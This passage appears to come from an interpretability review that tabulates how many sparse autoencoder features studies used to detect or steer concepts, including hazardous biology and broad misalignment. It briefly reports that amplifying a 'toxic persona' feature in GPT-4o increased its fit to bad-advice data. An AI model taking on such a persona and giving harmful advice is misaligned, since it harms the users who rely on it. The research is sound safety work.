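| Pornography in general | SAE features in five layers, Qwen2.5-3B | 309 | Reading |
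| Gender in biographies | SAE features in several parts of Pythia-70M | 55 | Intervention |
| Hazardous biology | SAE features in one layer, Gemma 2 2B | 5 to 20 | Intervention |
| Broad misalignment | SAE features in one layer, GPT-4o | 1 strongest, 10 selected | Intervention |
| Broad misalignment | SAE features, four open models | About 6 per model | Intervention |

Broad misalignment has one of the lowest counts in the table, but much of this is due to how the studies counted features. Weng and colleagues listed every feature that passed a threshold, which gives a large number for any subject with many parts. The misalignment studies looked for features that were powerful enough on their own, so they needed only one and had no reason to count weaker ones. The SAEs also range from about 16,000 to 2.1 million features, and feature splitting alone could change the totals. In Safe-SAIL, changing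 the SAE's sparsity reduced the count for the same four subjects from 1,160 to zero, a bigger gap than any between the concepts in the table.

Comparisons within one study are more informative, but their results conflict. In Safe-SAIL, the profanity feature had a stronger effect than the pornography feature and did less damage, which fits the idea that concepts tied to particular words are more compact. Earlier results suggest the opposite. In Gurnee and colleagues' probes, detecting French, a property of whole passages, took fewer neurons than detecting the phrase "social security". Härle and colleagues' ordinary SAE needed hundreds of features even for concepts as narrow as usernames and telephone numbers.

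How much a concept helps the model predict text may matter more than how broad it is. Knowing that a passage is in French helps predict almost every word, whereas knowing one username helps little in predicting the next. A character's personality could be as useful as the language, since it affects everything the character says. Wang and colleagues found some support for this in GPT-4o. Amplifying the toxic persona feature alone made the model better at predicting all of their bad-advice datasets.
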